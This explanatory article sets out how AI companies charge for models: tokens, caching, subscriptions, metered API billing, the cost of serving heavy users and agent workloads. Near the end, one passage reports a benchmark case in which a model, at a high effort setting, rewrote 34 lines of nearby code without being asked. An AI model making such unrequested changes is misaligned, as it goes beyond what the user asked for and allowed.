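# How AI Providers Charge Heavy Users: Subscriptions, Metered Pricing and API Billing

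## What AI companies sell and how they charge for it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large language models, programs that read text and write text in reply. Most people use the models through an assistant on the web or a phone, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Individuals usually buy an assistant by flat subscription, a monthly price that does not change with use. Software developers mostly connect their own programs to the same models through an application programming interface, or API, and pay for the amount of text that goes in and comes out.

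A programmer can run a coding tool such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex on either a $100 subscription or an API account that charges for every request. The company absorbs most of the cost of a busy month on the subscription, while the programmer pays it on the API account.

### Tokens

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which may be short words, parts of longer words or punctuation marks. According to Puter's developer guide *Gemini API Pricing*, a token is roughly four characters or 0.75 English words, so a 1,500-word article comes to about 2,000 tokens. Companies quote prices per million tokens, and the rate depends on what the model does with them.

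Input tokens are everything the model reads, including the question, any attached files, the earlier conversation and the developer's standing instructions. The chips can process all of them at once. The model writes output tokens one at a time, running the whole network again for each. This ties up the chips for longer per token, so output costs more. On 21 November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the company's API price list, listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same two prices for a rival model.

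Much of the output never reaches the reader, because many models write out intermediate working before they answer. The assistant hides this working, called reasoning or thinking tokens, or shows only part of it. These tokens take as much computing as visible text, and companies charge the output rate for them. Google Cloud lists a single price for "response and reasoning", and CloudZero, a firm that helps companies track cloud costs, warns that bills will therefore be higher than the price page suggests. At $40 per million output tokens, a reply of 100 tokens costs less than half a cent, while 5,000 tokens of reasoning before it cost 20 cents. Users can often adjust a model's effort setting. OpenAI tells its business customers that a higher setting doesn't change the price per token but can change how many tokens a request uses.

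Cached tokens are input that the model has read recently. When several requests begin with the same text, the provider can process that text once and reuse the results, which saves most of the computing. OpenAI charges $0.40 per million cached tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, a twentieth of the ordinary input price, and Anthropic charges $0.20 for Fable 5.2. Storing the text costs extra. On Astra, the price is $10 per million tokens for 30 minutes or $20 for 12 hours.

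Leaving storage and extras aside, the bill for a request is a simple sum, with each rate in dollars per million tokens:

cost = (input tokens × input rate + cached tokens × cached rate + output tokens × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

A question with 1,000 tokens of fresh input and 500 tokens of output, reasoning included, costs 2.8 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Chats and agents

In a chat, a person reads each answer before asking again, so human reading speed limits use. With an agent, the user sets a goal and the model works toward it in many steps, such as opening a file, running a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Each step is a new request. Because the model keeps no memory between requests, the software resends the task's history each time, and the bill "grows with the square of how long a session runs", as Oz writes in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*.

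If each request is *k* tokens longer than the one before, the model reads *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* steps. Suppose an agent task takes 50 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the request and produces 500 tokens of output. The final request is only 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read 2.55 million tokens in total. At Astra's prices, that is $20.40 of input and $1 of output. Caching lowers the total to about $3: $0.98 to re-read old text, $1 to store new text and $1 for output. Even with caching, the task costs roughly a hundred times as much as the single chat question above.

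Agents can also run while their user sleeps. Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 can work on an engineering problem for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, which are copies of a model that each work on part of the job.

### Who bears the risk of heavy use

Every way of charging for AI settles, among other things, who pays when a customer uses far more than anyone expected.

Providers bear the cost of free use and contain it by limiting messages and the choice of model. *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* (Willison, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures from February 2026, which show more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and 50 million paying consumer subscribers. Providers may still get something from free users, such as advertising revenue or data. OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT Go* that it planned to test advertising on the free plan and on Go, its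 cheapest paid plan. Google lets developers use some models free through its API and uses what they send to improve its products.

Under a flat subscription the provider still carries the risk, but only up to the plan's limits. Claude's Pro plan has a five-hour limit and a weekly one. Anthropic notes that how fast a customer reaches them depends on the model, the length of the chats and the size of the files. A customer who reaches a limit can wait, upgrade or buy more usage. Limits do not guarantee a profit. By April 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that even the $200 ChatGPT plan was not profitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic adds $200 premium subscription for heavy Claude users*. A few customers cause much of the problem. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic described one who "consumed tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". Light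 users pay full price even in months when they barely open the app.

Businesses buy seats, each a licence for one named employee. Lindy, a software company, puts ChatGPT Business at $25 per user per month, or $20 with annual billing, and AI Toolbox's *Claude Pricing* gives $25 or $125 for a seat on Claude's Team plan. When the seat price is flat, the provider bears the cost of heavy use, as it does with a consumer plan. Anthropic's Enterprise plan now costs $20 per seat plus API prices for all use, so the employer pays for heavy use. Economists call this a two-part tariff, a fixed fee plus a price per unit. OpenAI's *Pricing* describes one plan for software teams that has no seat fee, only a charge for use.

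Credits are a balance that the customer buys in advance or receives with a plan and then spends on usage. A customer who buys a fixed amount cannot overspend, but the credits may run out in the middle of a job. Many plans therefore offer a way to continue. Claude subscribers can switch on "usage credits", which charge API prices for work beyond the allowance, according to The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use*. Use beyond the allowance that the provider bills separately is called overage.

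Under metered pricing, the normal arrangement for the API, the customer bears the financial risk of heavy use. If a badly written agent repeats itself overnight, the customer pays for every token it uses. The provider loses money on heavy use only if its price per token is below its cost. Metering also lets the provider set prices by how soon the customer needs results. Google's paid API takes half off for batch jobs, while Anthropic charges double for a mode that runs up to 2.5 times faster.

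Large customers can sign a committed contract, promising to spend a set amount in return for better terms. They bear the risk of using too little as well as too much, and the provider gains predictable revenue. Google Cloud offers discounts for committed spending, and Anthropic lists "tiered incentives on committed spend" for Enterprise customers who buy through its sales staff. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), a Toulouse School of Economics account of research by Alex Smolin and two co-authors, describes API prices as linear, without volume discounts. This is true of the published rate per token, but not of everything a large buyer can negotiate or sign up to.

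Customers can also pay for AI through another company's product. Quora's Poe and GitHub Copilot give subscribers a monthly budget that works across models from several companies. The reseller pays the AI company, so it must make sure its own subscribers don't use more than they pay for. According to TSE, Copilot limits the risk of overuse by charging a fixed price for each request beyond the monthly budget.

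### Prices in late 2026

The API prices for the leading models come from the companies themselves. OpenAI's and Anthropic's are as of 21 November 2026, and Google's are as of 29 November, for the rate that began on 1 December. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists the three Pro prices, Anthropic lists the price of Claude Pro, and Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* lists the price of Max. The other subscription prices come from outside guides: Lindy's for ChatGPT Go and Plus, AI Toolbox's for Claude Ultra, and CloudZero's for Google's AI Plus and AI Ultra. The price of AI Pro comes from Gizchina's *Google Prepares New Gemini AI Subscription Tier Codenamed Neon*, and the price of Claude Sonnet 5.5 comes from NoCode MBA's *Claude Pricing 2026*, updated on 16 October.

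| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consumer plans, per month** | | | |
| Cheapest paid plan | Go, $8 | Pro, $20 | AI Plus, $7.99 |
| Standard plan | Plus, $20 | Pro, $20 | AI Pro, about $20 |
| Plans for heavy users | Pro, $100, $200 or $500 | Max, $100; Ultra, $200 | AI Ultra, from $99.99 |
| **API, per million tokens** | | | |
| Leading model | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
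| Input | $8 | $8 | $4 |
| Cached input | $0.40 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Output | $40 | $40 | $20 |
| Cheaper model | GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| Input / output | $2 / $10 | $2 / $10 | $1.50 / $7.50 |

These prices change quickly. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less per token than Fable 5.1, and Google's promotional credits halved the price of Carbon until 30 November. Monthly subscription prices change less often, though what subscribers get for the money also changes.

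The $20 price dates from February 2023, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plus. In December 2024, OpenAI added ChatGPT Pro at $200 a month. *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT* (Metz, 2024) reported that the plan included unlimited access to the company's most powerful models. Anthropic followed in April 2025 with Max, at $100 and $200, and said that more access had been the top request from its most active users (Anthropic, 2025). In April 2026, OpenAI added a $100 plan between its $20 and $200 plans, as VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Pro $100 tier with 5x usage limits for Codex*. Google still had no plan between $20 and $250 at that point, but it added one at about $100 soon afterwards. The newest plan is a $500 version of ChatGPT Pro, which includes a much faster mode.

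### Value, cost and surplus

Suppose a student, an accountant and a programmer all subscribe to the same $20 plan. The most they would pay each month, called their willingness to pay, is $25 for the student, $60 for the accountant and $900 for the programmer. Serving them costs the company $3, $12 and $150 a month, mostly for chips and electricity. These are the total marginal costs of each customer's use, marginal cost being the cost of serving one more unit. They leave out the cost of training the model, which is the same however many questions customers ask.

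Consumer surplus is willingness to pay minus the price, summed over customers. Here it is $5 + $40 + $880, or $925. The company takes in $60, spends $165 and loses $105. The service still creates $820 of value, because it is worth $985 to the three customers and costs $165 to run.

If the company replaces the flat fee with a price per token set at twice its marginal cost, the student pays $6, the accountant $24 and the programmer $300. Assuming their usage doesn't change, the company earns a profit of $165 and consumer surplus falls to $655. Total surplus is still $820, but it is divided differently.

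People do change their habits when prices change, however, and economists measure how much with price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. Under the flat fee an extra request costs the programmer nothing, so it makes sense to start a job worth ten cents even if running it costs the company two dollars. TSE explains that economists treat marginal cost as the efficient price because customers then buy only the use that is worth at least what it costs to supply. A company that charged only marginal cost would have nothing left to pay for training. TSE predicts that a profit-seeking firm will offer a menu of plans on which heavy users pay more in total but often less per token.

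The programmer's $300 also illustrates API-equivalent value, which is what a subscriber's use would have cost at published API prices. In the example, it is twice what the company spent and a third of what the programmer would have been willing to pay. In real cases, the company's cost and the subscriber's willingness to pay are usually unknown. In May 2026 Willison, a software developer, estimated that his past 30 days of work with Claude Code and Codex would have cost $2,180.16 through the API. He had paid $200, for a $100 plan from each company. The estimate measures his discount from API list prices, but serving him could have cost the companies far less, and he might have cut back sharply if he had had to pay those prices.

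## Measuring how much users consume and what they cost to serve

To tell whether subscribers like Willison are profitable, a provider needs to know how much each one uses and what that use costs. Providers can see both numbers but rarely publish either, so outsiders estimate them from company statements, spending data and experiments.

### Break-even use

A subscriber's break-even use is the amount at which serving them costs exactly what they pay:

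break-even use = monthly price ÷ cost per unit

A provider can measure usage in millions of tokens, as long as the cost per million reflects the usual mix of input, cached and output tokens. If it charges $20 a month and spends an average of $2 to serve a million tokens, it breaks even on a subscriber who uses 10 million tokens a month.

The plan as a whole makes money if average use is below that point, and the average can be far from what a typical subscriber uses. Suppose that of 100 subscribers, 80 use 1 million tokens a month, 15 use 8 million and five use 100 million. Together they use 700 million tokens, which cost $1,400 to serve, and they pay $2,000. The provider keeps $600, even though it loses $180 on each of the five heavy users and needs the profit from ten light users to cover each loss.

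If the five heavy users double their use, the total rises to 1,200 million tokens and the cost to $2,400, so the provider loses $400 a month. Ninety-five of the 100 subscribers are still profitable, and the typical one still uses a million tokens.

### How unevenly customers use AI

In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers. In a statement that Willison quoted, it estimated that the limits would "apply to less than 5% of subscribers based on current usage". The email to subscribers, posted online as *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, gave the same estimate. Anthropic did not publish how much of its computing those subscribers used.

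According to the email, some people also shared accounts or resold access, so some of the heaviest "users" were probably several people behind one login. Others left Claude Code running around the clock. Anthropic told VentureBeat that most subscribers on its top plan could expect 240 to 480 hours of Sonnet 4 a week. A week has 168 hours, so a subscriber could use up that allowance only by running multiple sessions at once.

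More recent figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Claude Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026. The top 5% of Enterprise users with Claude Code spent about 20 times as much.

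The comparison is therefore between the heaviest coders and office workers who do not use the coding tool at all. It implies that the top group spent up to about $1,500 a month each, but not how much more that is than an ordinary programmer spends. Their spending is also revenue, because Enterprise customers pay API prices. An employee who spends $1,500 is thus one of Anthropic's best customers, while a subscriber with the same usage on a $200 plan could be one of its worst.

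Software companies that build AI into their own products have estimated how concentrated their AI costs are. On 23 October 2026, SaaStr, a publication for software businesses, ran the headline "1% of Your Users Now Drive 75% of Your AI Costs". *What AI usage brakes mean for your SaaS plan* (Owen, 2026) reports that a pricing consultant told SaaStr a company might solve 60% to 80% of its cost problem with limits that affect about 4% of users.

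These numbers may rest on very few companies. *Key Takeaways*, a set of notes on a talk by Ulrik Lehrskov-Schmidt about managing AI costs, describes a client with a couple of hundred million dollars in annual revenue where 0.1% of users caused 75% of the generative AI bill. Lehrskov-Schmidt called the pattern a "double hockey stick", and the same phrase appears in SaaStr's headline, so the 1% and 0.1% figures may have the same source, even though they differ by a factor of ten. If 1% of users cause 75% of the cost, each of them costs about 300 times as much as the average user outside that group. If 0.1% do, each costs about 3,000 times as much. Both figures describe software companies' customers, and ChatGPT or Claude subscribers may be different.

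The "double" in the phrase refers to two uneven distributions. Software companies have long known that a few customers get most of the value from a product. With AI products, a few customers also account for most of the cost, and Lehrskov-Schmidt argued that these need not be the same customers. A customer may use many tokens on work that is worth little to them. Charging that customer more could drive them away without much loss to either side.

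Spending is similarly concentrated. The top 1% of customers account for 80% of what Anthropic and OpenAI earn from business, according to 许, in *AI交易裂缝扩大*, which uses data from Ramp, a corporate card company that tracks payments by more than 70,000 American businesses. The research firm YipitData, using a different sample, found that Anthropic's top 1% brought in 46% of its August revenue, up from 25% a year earlier. Some of these customers are resellers with many users of their own. Willison cites a 2025 report that two coding products, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, brought in $1.2 billion of Anthropic's revenue, which was then $4 billion a year.

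Tunguz (2026), in *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer*, estimated that the top 1% of software companies spend $89,000 a year on AI for each engineer, about 650 times the median company's $137. A provider's growth can therefore depend on a small number of companies. In Ramp's data, spending by the heaviest spenders peaked in July, as reported in SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026).

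Consumer spending looks less concentrated, partly because flat plans hide differences in use. A YipitData panel, published in October by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that 4.5% of US consumers pay for a leading chatbot. The top 1% of spenders average about $900 a month and provide nearly a fifth of the revenue, according to ClawBeat's *Few people pay for AI, but those who do spend big* (2026). This implies that the average spender pays a little under $50 a month. Many of the biggest spenders favour automation and creative tools such as n8n and Higgsfield. In this data, a programmer who uses up a $200 Claude plan every week looks the same as a subscriber who forgot to cancel one.

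### Why agents widen the gap

Agents are not limited by a person's reading speed, and they also use far more tokens per task. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this token use in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, giving eight models 500 real problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs that programmers had reported in open-source software. Each model tried each problem four times without human help, for a total of 16,000 attempts.

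An average attempt used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-question coding puzzle and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. The paper's abstract rounds the difference to 1,000 times. Input made up most of the cost, even with caching, because the model repeatedly processed the same material.

The 50-step agent task described earlier used about 1,700 times as many tokens as the single chat question but cost only about 100 times as much at list prices, because most of its tokens were cached. A provider that estimates the cost of serving heavy users from raw token counts will therefore overstate it.

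Costs also vary between attempts at the same problem. On average, the most expensive of four attempts cost about twice as much as the cheapest, though in the most extreme cases one attempt used 30 times as many tokens as another. The differences between problems were larger, with the most expensive problem using about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest.

Using more tokens often did not improve results. When Bai and colleagues ranked each problem's four attempts by cost, success rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. They also carried on when they were stuck. On 100 problems that no model solved, Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, used about 2 million more tokens than it did on the problems that every model solved, while OpenAI's GPT-5 used less than half a million more. Across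 all the problems, Kimi-K2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, so the bill depends on the model as well as the task.

These costs are hard to predict. Experts' existing estimates of how long each problem would take a professional programmer were only weakly related to token use, with a rank correlation of 0.32. About 7% of the problems that experts thought would take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem they thought would take over an hour. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to predict their own token use before starting, the best correlation with actual use was only 0.39, and every model's predictions were too low.

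People who pay by the token therefore find it hard to budget for a single job. The variation between runs matters less to a provider selling a monthly plan, because a subscriber who runs hundreds of tasks gets a mixture of cheap and expensive ones. But the differences between subscribers do not average out. At the list prices used earlier, someone who asks ten questions a day uses about $8 of tokens a month. A programmer who gives an agent 20 tasks on each of 21 working days, at about $3 a task, uses $1,260. Both might pay $20 if the plan's limits allowed that much use.

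Providers and customers can both reduce the cost of a task. Anthropic told investors that customers pay about 40% less per task with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Customers can also save by writing clearer instructions. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) compared different ways of specifying the same coding tasks and found that careful specification substantially reduced token use on some of them. It also found that a cheap trial could predict what a new task would cost, which the models in Bai and colleagues' study could not do by guessing.

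The models in that study are older than the ones people pay for now, and newer agents can work for much longer, so the exact ratios have probably changed. Long histories and repeated rereading still cause high use.

### What a subscription is worth at API prices

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and AI, bought every subscription that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to test how much use a flat plan allows. It ran test workloads and calculated what the maximum use would have cost through the API. At API prices, a $200 Claude plan allowed up to about $8,000 of use a month and a $200 ChatGPT plan about $14,000, or 40 and 70 times the subscription price, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*. Before the test, the usual rule of thumb was that a $200 plan allowed at most about $2,000 of use, according to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*.

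Willison ran ccusage, a tool that estimates the API price of past work, on a month of his own usage. It gave $1,199.79 for Claude Code, about 12 times the price of his Claude plan, and $980.37 for Codex, about 10 times the price of his ChatGPT plan. He described himself as a moderately heavy user and said he was not running agents at all hours.

His Claude figure is close to what the top 5% of Claude Code users at Enterprise customers spent a few months later, although their employers paid in full. The comparison is rough because the dates and models differ.

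API-equivalent value depends on API prices as well as usage. After the price cut that came with Fable 5.2, a subscriber who sends the same tokens as before appears to get a fifth less from the plan, although neither the subscriber nor the provider has lost anything.

The $14,000 is OpenAI's list price for the usage, not what it cost OpenAI to provide, though Tom's Guide described it as "compute". Headlines tend to treat such figures as the provider's loss.

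### What subscribers cost to serve

The cost of producing a token depends on how busy the servers are. Suppose buying, housing and powering a server costs $50 an hour, averaged over its working life, and the server can produce 10 million output tokens an hour at full capacity. Each million tokens then costs $5. If customers' requests use only half that capacity, the hourly cost hardly changes, so each million costs about $10. Providers process many customers' requests together to keep the servers full.

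List prices include a margin on top of this cost, and the SemiAnalysis figures include an estimate of that margin. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reports that the $200 Claude plan breaks even when a subscriber uses about 10% of the allowance. It describes this as the point where the API price of the use equals the subscription fee, but 10% of the $8,000 allowance is $800 at API prices, not $200. The plan would break even at that point only if serving the use cost a quarter of the list price.

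KOCPC's other figures fit the same assumption. At full use, the gross margin on the $200 Claude plan would be -900%, meaning the provider spends $2,000 to earn $200. For the $200 ChatGPT plan it would be -1,650%, or $3,500 spent to earn $200. The table applies the 25% figure to four plans. The allowances for the $20 plans follow from KOCPC's break-even shares.

| Plan | Monthly price | Full allowance at API prices | Cost to serve at 25% of API prices | Break-even share of allowance |
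|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | $20 | about $400 | about $100 | 20% |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | about $700 | about $175 | 11.4% |
| Claude, $200 plan | $200 | about $8,000 | about $2,000 | 10% |
| ChatGPT Pro, $200 plan | $200 | about $14,000 | about $3,500 | 5.7% |

The 25% is an outside firm's assumption, and neither company has confirmed it. Anthropic's prospectus, as reported by 华尔街见闻, allows a rough check. The company earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026, up from $0.40 in early 2025. Computing therefore took about 48 cents of each dollar of revenue. If that spending includes training, as the very low 2025 figure suggests, then serving customers took less than 48 cents. Many customers also paid less than list price through subscriptions, which would make the cost an even smaller share of list price. The 25% estimate is consistent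 with this, and anything much above 50% would be hard to explain.

Anthropic's overall profit or loss is a weaker measure of serving costs because its total costs also include research and staff. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company returned to an operating loss that quarter on revenue of $17 billion.

If serving costs 25% of list price, Willison's month cost the two companies about $545, and if it costs 48%, the month cost them about $1,050. He paid $200, so he was probably unprofitable on either estimate, but the likely loss is hundreds of dollars, not the $1,980 suggested by comparing his payment with list price. The companies would break even on him if serving cost about 9% of list price.

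Most subscribers use much less than their plans allow. If 5% of subscribers on the $200 Claude plan used their whole allowance, the plan would break even as long as the other 95% used about 5% of theirs on average. With the same share of subscribers using their whole allowance on the $200 ChatGPT plan, the rest would have to average under 1% for the plan to break even.

Anthropic's "less than 5%" is an unreliable guide to how common heavy users are, because it covered all subscribers in 2025, including those on the $20 plan, and people who expect to use a lot tend to buy the more expensive plans. Altman's remark that OpenAI was losing money on its $200 plan is consistent with this. The $20 plans attract more people who only chat, and their unused allowance can offset much of others' heavy use.

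All these calculations use an average cost per token, but the cost of one more request depends on when it arrives. Providers commit to much of their computing capacity in advance. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or about $1.7 million an hour, through May 2029 for capacity in SpaceX's data centres, according to a SpaceX filing that Willison quotes. When some of that capacity is idle, an extra request costs Anthropic little more than electricity. A subscriber's agent that runs overnight may use computing time that would otherwise go unused, and Google sells such time through half-price batch jobs in its API.

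When the chips are full, the provider can serve a subscriber only by delaying or turning away someone else. Suppose an agent task has a list price of $3 and costs the provider an average of 75 cents to serve, or 25% of list price. At a quiet hour, the task might add only a few cents to the electricity bill. If it displaces a business customer who would have paid the full API price, the provider loses $3 in revenue, which economists call an opportunity cost.

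Anthropic told investors that it has always had less computing capacity than its customers want, so it probably faces the higher cost much of the time. It did not explain how it divides that capacity between subscribers and API customers. In April 2026 it stopped letting subscribers use their plans with OpenClaw, an outside agent tool. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, defended the decision by citing capacity. He wrote that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", as quoted in *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026).

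During a shortage, API-equivalent value comes closer to measuring what a heavy subscriber costs the provider. It is still an upper limit for most requests, because some customers who have to wait will come back an hour later and pay the same price.

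## Setting a price per token

An API price list includes more than the headline rates for input and output, and for agents the smaller entries can matter more than those rates.

### The lines of a bill

Anthropic charges the following for Claude Opus 5.5, the model it recommends for most everyday work.

| Line on the bill | Price |
|---|---|
| Input | $4 per million tokens |
| Output | $20 per million tokens |
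| Cache write, stored for five minutes | $5 per million tokens |
| Cache write, stored for one hour | $8 per million tokens |
| Cache read | $0.20 per million tokens |
| Batch processing | half the input and output rates |
| Fast mode | double the input and output rates |
| Processing only in the US | 10% more on every token |
| Web search | $10 per 1,000 searches, plus tokens |
| Running code | $0.05 an hour after 1,550 free hours a month |
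| Hosting an agent | $0.08 per hour of running time, plus tokens |

Caching takes up three lines because storing text for five minutes, storing it for an hour and re-reading it each have a separate price. Five minutes of storage adds $1 per million tokens to the ordinary input price, and each re-read saves $3.80, so one re-read is enough to recover the extra cost. An hour of storage adds $4, so it takes two. If an agent pauses for longer than the storage lasts, the customer has to pay to store everything again. Storing a history of 140,000 tokens for another five minutes costs 70 cents, compared with 2.8 cents to read it from the cache.

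Batch processing suits a company that wants to sort a million old support tickets, but not an agent, which needs the result of one step before it can start the next. Anthropic gives no batch discount on the agents it hosts.

Some providers also charge a higher rate per token for long requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for the model before GPT-6.2 Astra, lists double the usual input and cache rates for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens. At a usual input rate of $10 per million tokens, an uncached prompt of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72 and one of 273,000 costs $5.46. In 2025 Anthropic had a similar rule for requests of more than 200,000 tokens, but it now charges the same rate per token at any length.

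Tools add tokens as well as fees. A web search costs one cent on Anthropic's API, and the customer also pays for the search results as input. Fetching a page has no separate fee, but a typical research paper PDF comes to about 125,000 tokens, or 50 cents of input on Opus 5.5. The paper then stays in the agent's history, and re-reading it from the cache costs another 2.5 cents at each later step. Even unused tools add to the bill, because the software sends their descriptions with every request. Anthropic's browser tools add about 6,600 tokens per request, which over 50 steps comes to $1.32 without caching and about 10 cents with it.

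### What an agent task costs

The agent task in the first section started with an empty history, but an agent usually starts with instructions, tool descriptions and some of the user's files. Suppose an agent running on Opus 5.5 starts with 20,000 tokens of this material and takes 50 steps. At each step it reads 2,000 new tokens, such as files and test results, and writes 500, which adds 2,500 tokens to the history.

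The first request is 20,000 tokens long and the last is 142,500. Over the whole task the model reads

50 × 20,000 + 2,500 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 4,062,500 tokens

Of the 4,062,500 input tokens, 142,500 are new and 3,920,000 repeat text from earlier steps. The model writes 50 × 500 = 25,000 tokens.

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without caching** | | | |
| Input | 4,062,500 | $4 | $16.250 |
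| Output | 25,000 | $20 | $0.500 |
| Total | | | **$16.750** |
| **With caching** | | | |
| Cache writes | 142,500 | $5 | $0.713 |
| Cache reads | 3,920,000 | $0.20 | $0.784 |
| Output | 25,000 | $20 | $0.500 |
| Total | | | **$1.997** |

Caching cuts the bill by 88%. It also raises output's share of the bill from 3% to 25%, although output is 0.6% of the tokens with or without caching. If the model also wrote 1,000 reasoning tokens at each step, they would add $1, increasing the cached bill by half, even if the software never sent them back as input.

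The lower figure applies only if the cache works every time. If a tenth of the repeated tokens missed the cache and Anthropic charged for storing them again, the task would cost $3.88. Two customers running the same agent at the same list prices can therefore pay quite different amounts, depending on how well their software keeps the start of each request unchanged and how long the agent sits idle.

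### Why the price per token can mislead

Customers care about the cost of finishing a task, which depends on both the number of tokens and the price per token. Either can change while the advertised prices stay the same.

In September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the same price as Fable 5, $10 for input and $50 for output, but cut the price of cache reads by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The 50-step task would have cost $6.95 on Fable 5 and $4.01 on Fable 5.1, or 42% less.

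Costs can also rise when token prices stay the same. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* reports that Opus 4.7 cost 30% to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same token rates. Much of the increase probably came from a new tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. According to Anthropic's pricing page, as quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the tokenizer for Claude 4.7 and later models produces about 30% more tokens for the same text, so customers pay about 30% more for that text at the same token rates.

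The change also complicates comparisons over time. Text that came to a million tokens on Opus 4.6 comes to about 1.3 million on Opus 5.5, so it costs about $5.20 as input instead of $5, even though the price per million input tokens fell 20%, from $5 to $4. Only cache reads are clearly cheaper, at about 26 cents for that text instead of 50.

Companies also split text into tokens differently. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) sent identical text to a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, and the Qwen model's tokenizer produced 1.34 to 1.40 times as many tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 have the same headline prices, but the same document may cost more on one than the other.

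A model with a lower price per token may also need more tokens to do the same job. Opus 5's token prices were half those of Fable 5, but its average cost per task was only 26% lower on the Intelligence Index, a set of tests run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Opus 5 at its highest effort setting cost an average of $2.03 per task and Fable 5 cost $2.75, according to the newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. This suggests that Opus 5 used nearly 50% more tokens.

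Those extra tokens do not always produce a better answer. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored slightly worse on two coding benchmarks at its highest effort setting than at the one below. In an example from Cheng-Yuan Lee, who developed one of the benchmarks, Opus 5 fixed a bug at the lowest setting by changing a single character. At the second-highest setting, it fixed the same bug but also rewrote 34 lines of nearby code without being asked. The benchmark counts such changes as errors.

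The 40% saving that Anthropic reported to investors is also a reduction in cost per task, from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Rijo calls it one of the few concrete product figures in the prospectus. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, input and output prices fell by 20%, the price of cache reads fell by 60%, and the new model uses fewer tokens per task.

The price cuts alone could produce a saving of that size. The 50-step task costs $3.48 on Opus 5 and $2.00 on Opus 5.5, which is 43% less for exactly the same tokens. Without caching, it would be only 20% cheaper. If cache reads make up a share *s* of a customer's Opus 5 bill, the price cuts save

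20% + 40% × *s*

A customer whose bill is half cache reads saves 40%. Someone who sends short, unrelated questions saves 20%, plus any saving from the model using fewer tokens. Anthropic describes its figure as an estimate for "typical workloads billed by token", so a company should test both models on some of its own tasks before budgeting for a 40% saving.

### Who counts the tokens

The provider counts the tokens it bills for. A customer can estimate the input in advance with a counting tool, though Anthropic's tool runs on Anthropic's own system. Output is harder to check. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025). The APIs for most of these models returned the text and the number of tokens but did not show how the model had split the text.

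The way a word is split affects the bill, because the same word can be one token or several. Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of a model that answers a question with "Damascus", written as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A dishonest provider could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much. The customer would receive the same word and could not detect the overcharge.

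A provider's profit can be modeled as the revenue from the tokens it reports minus the cost of the tokens its language model actually generated. Reporting more tokens raises revenue without changing the cost of generation, so a provider that charges per token always has a financial incentive to report that the same text was split into more tokens.

Requiring providers to reveal how likely the model was to choose each token would expose absurd splits, such as "Damascus" in four pieces, which a model would almost never write. Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is computationally hard, but a dishonest provider can overcharge with any longer split that looks plausible. They wrote a fast algorithm to find such splits and tested it on open models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, using prompts from a public site where people compare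 chatbots. In many cases the algorithm brought in more extra revenue than it cost to run.

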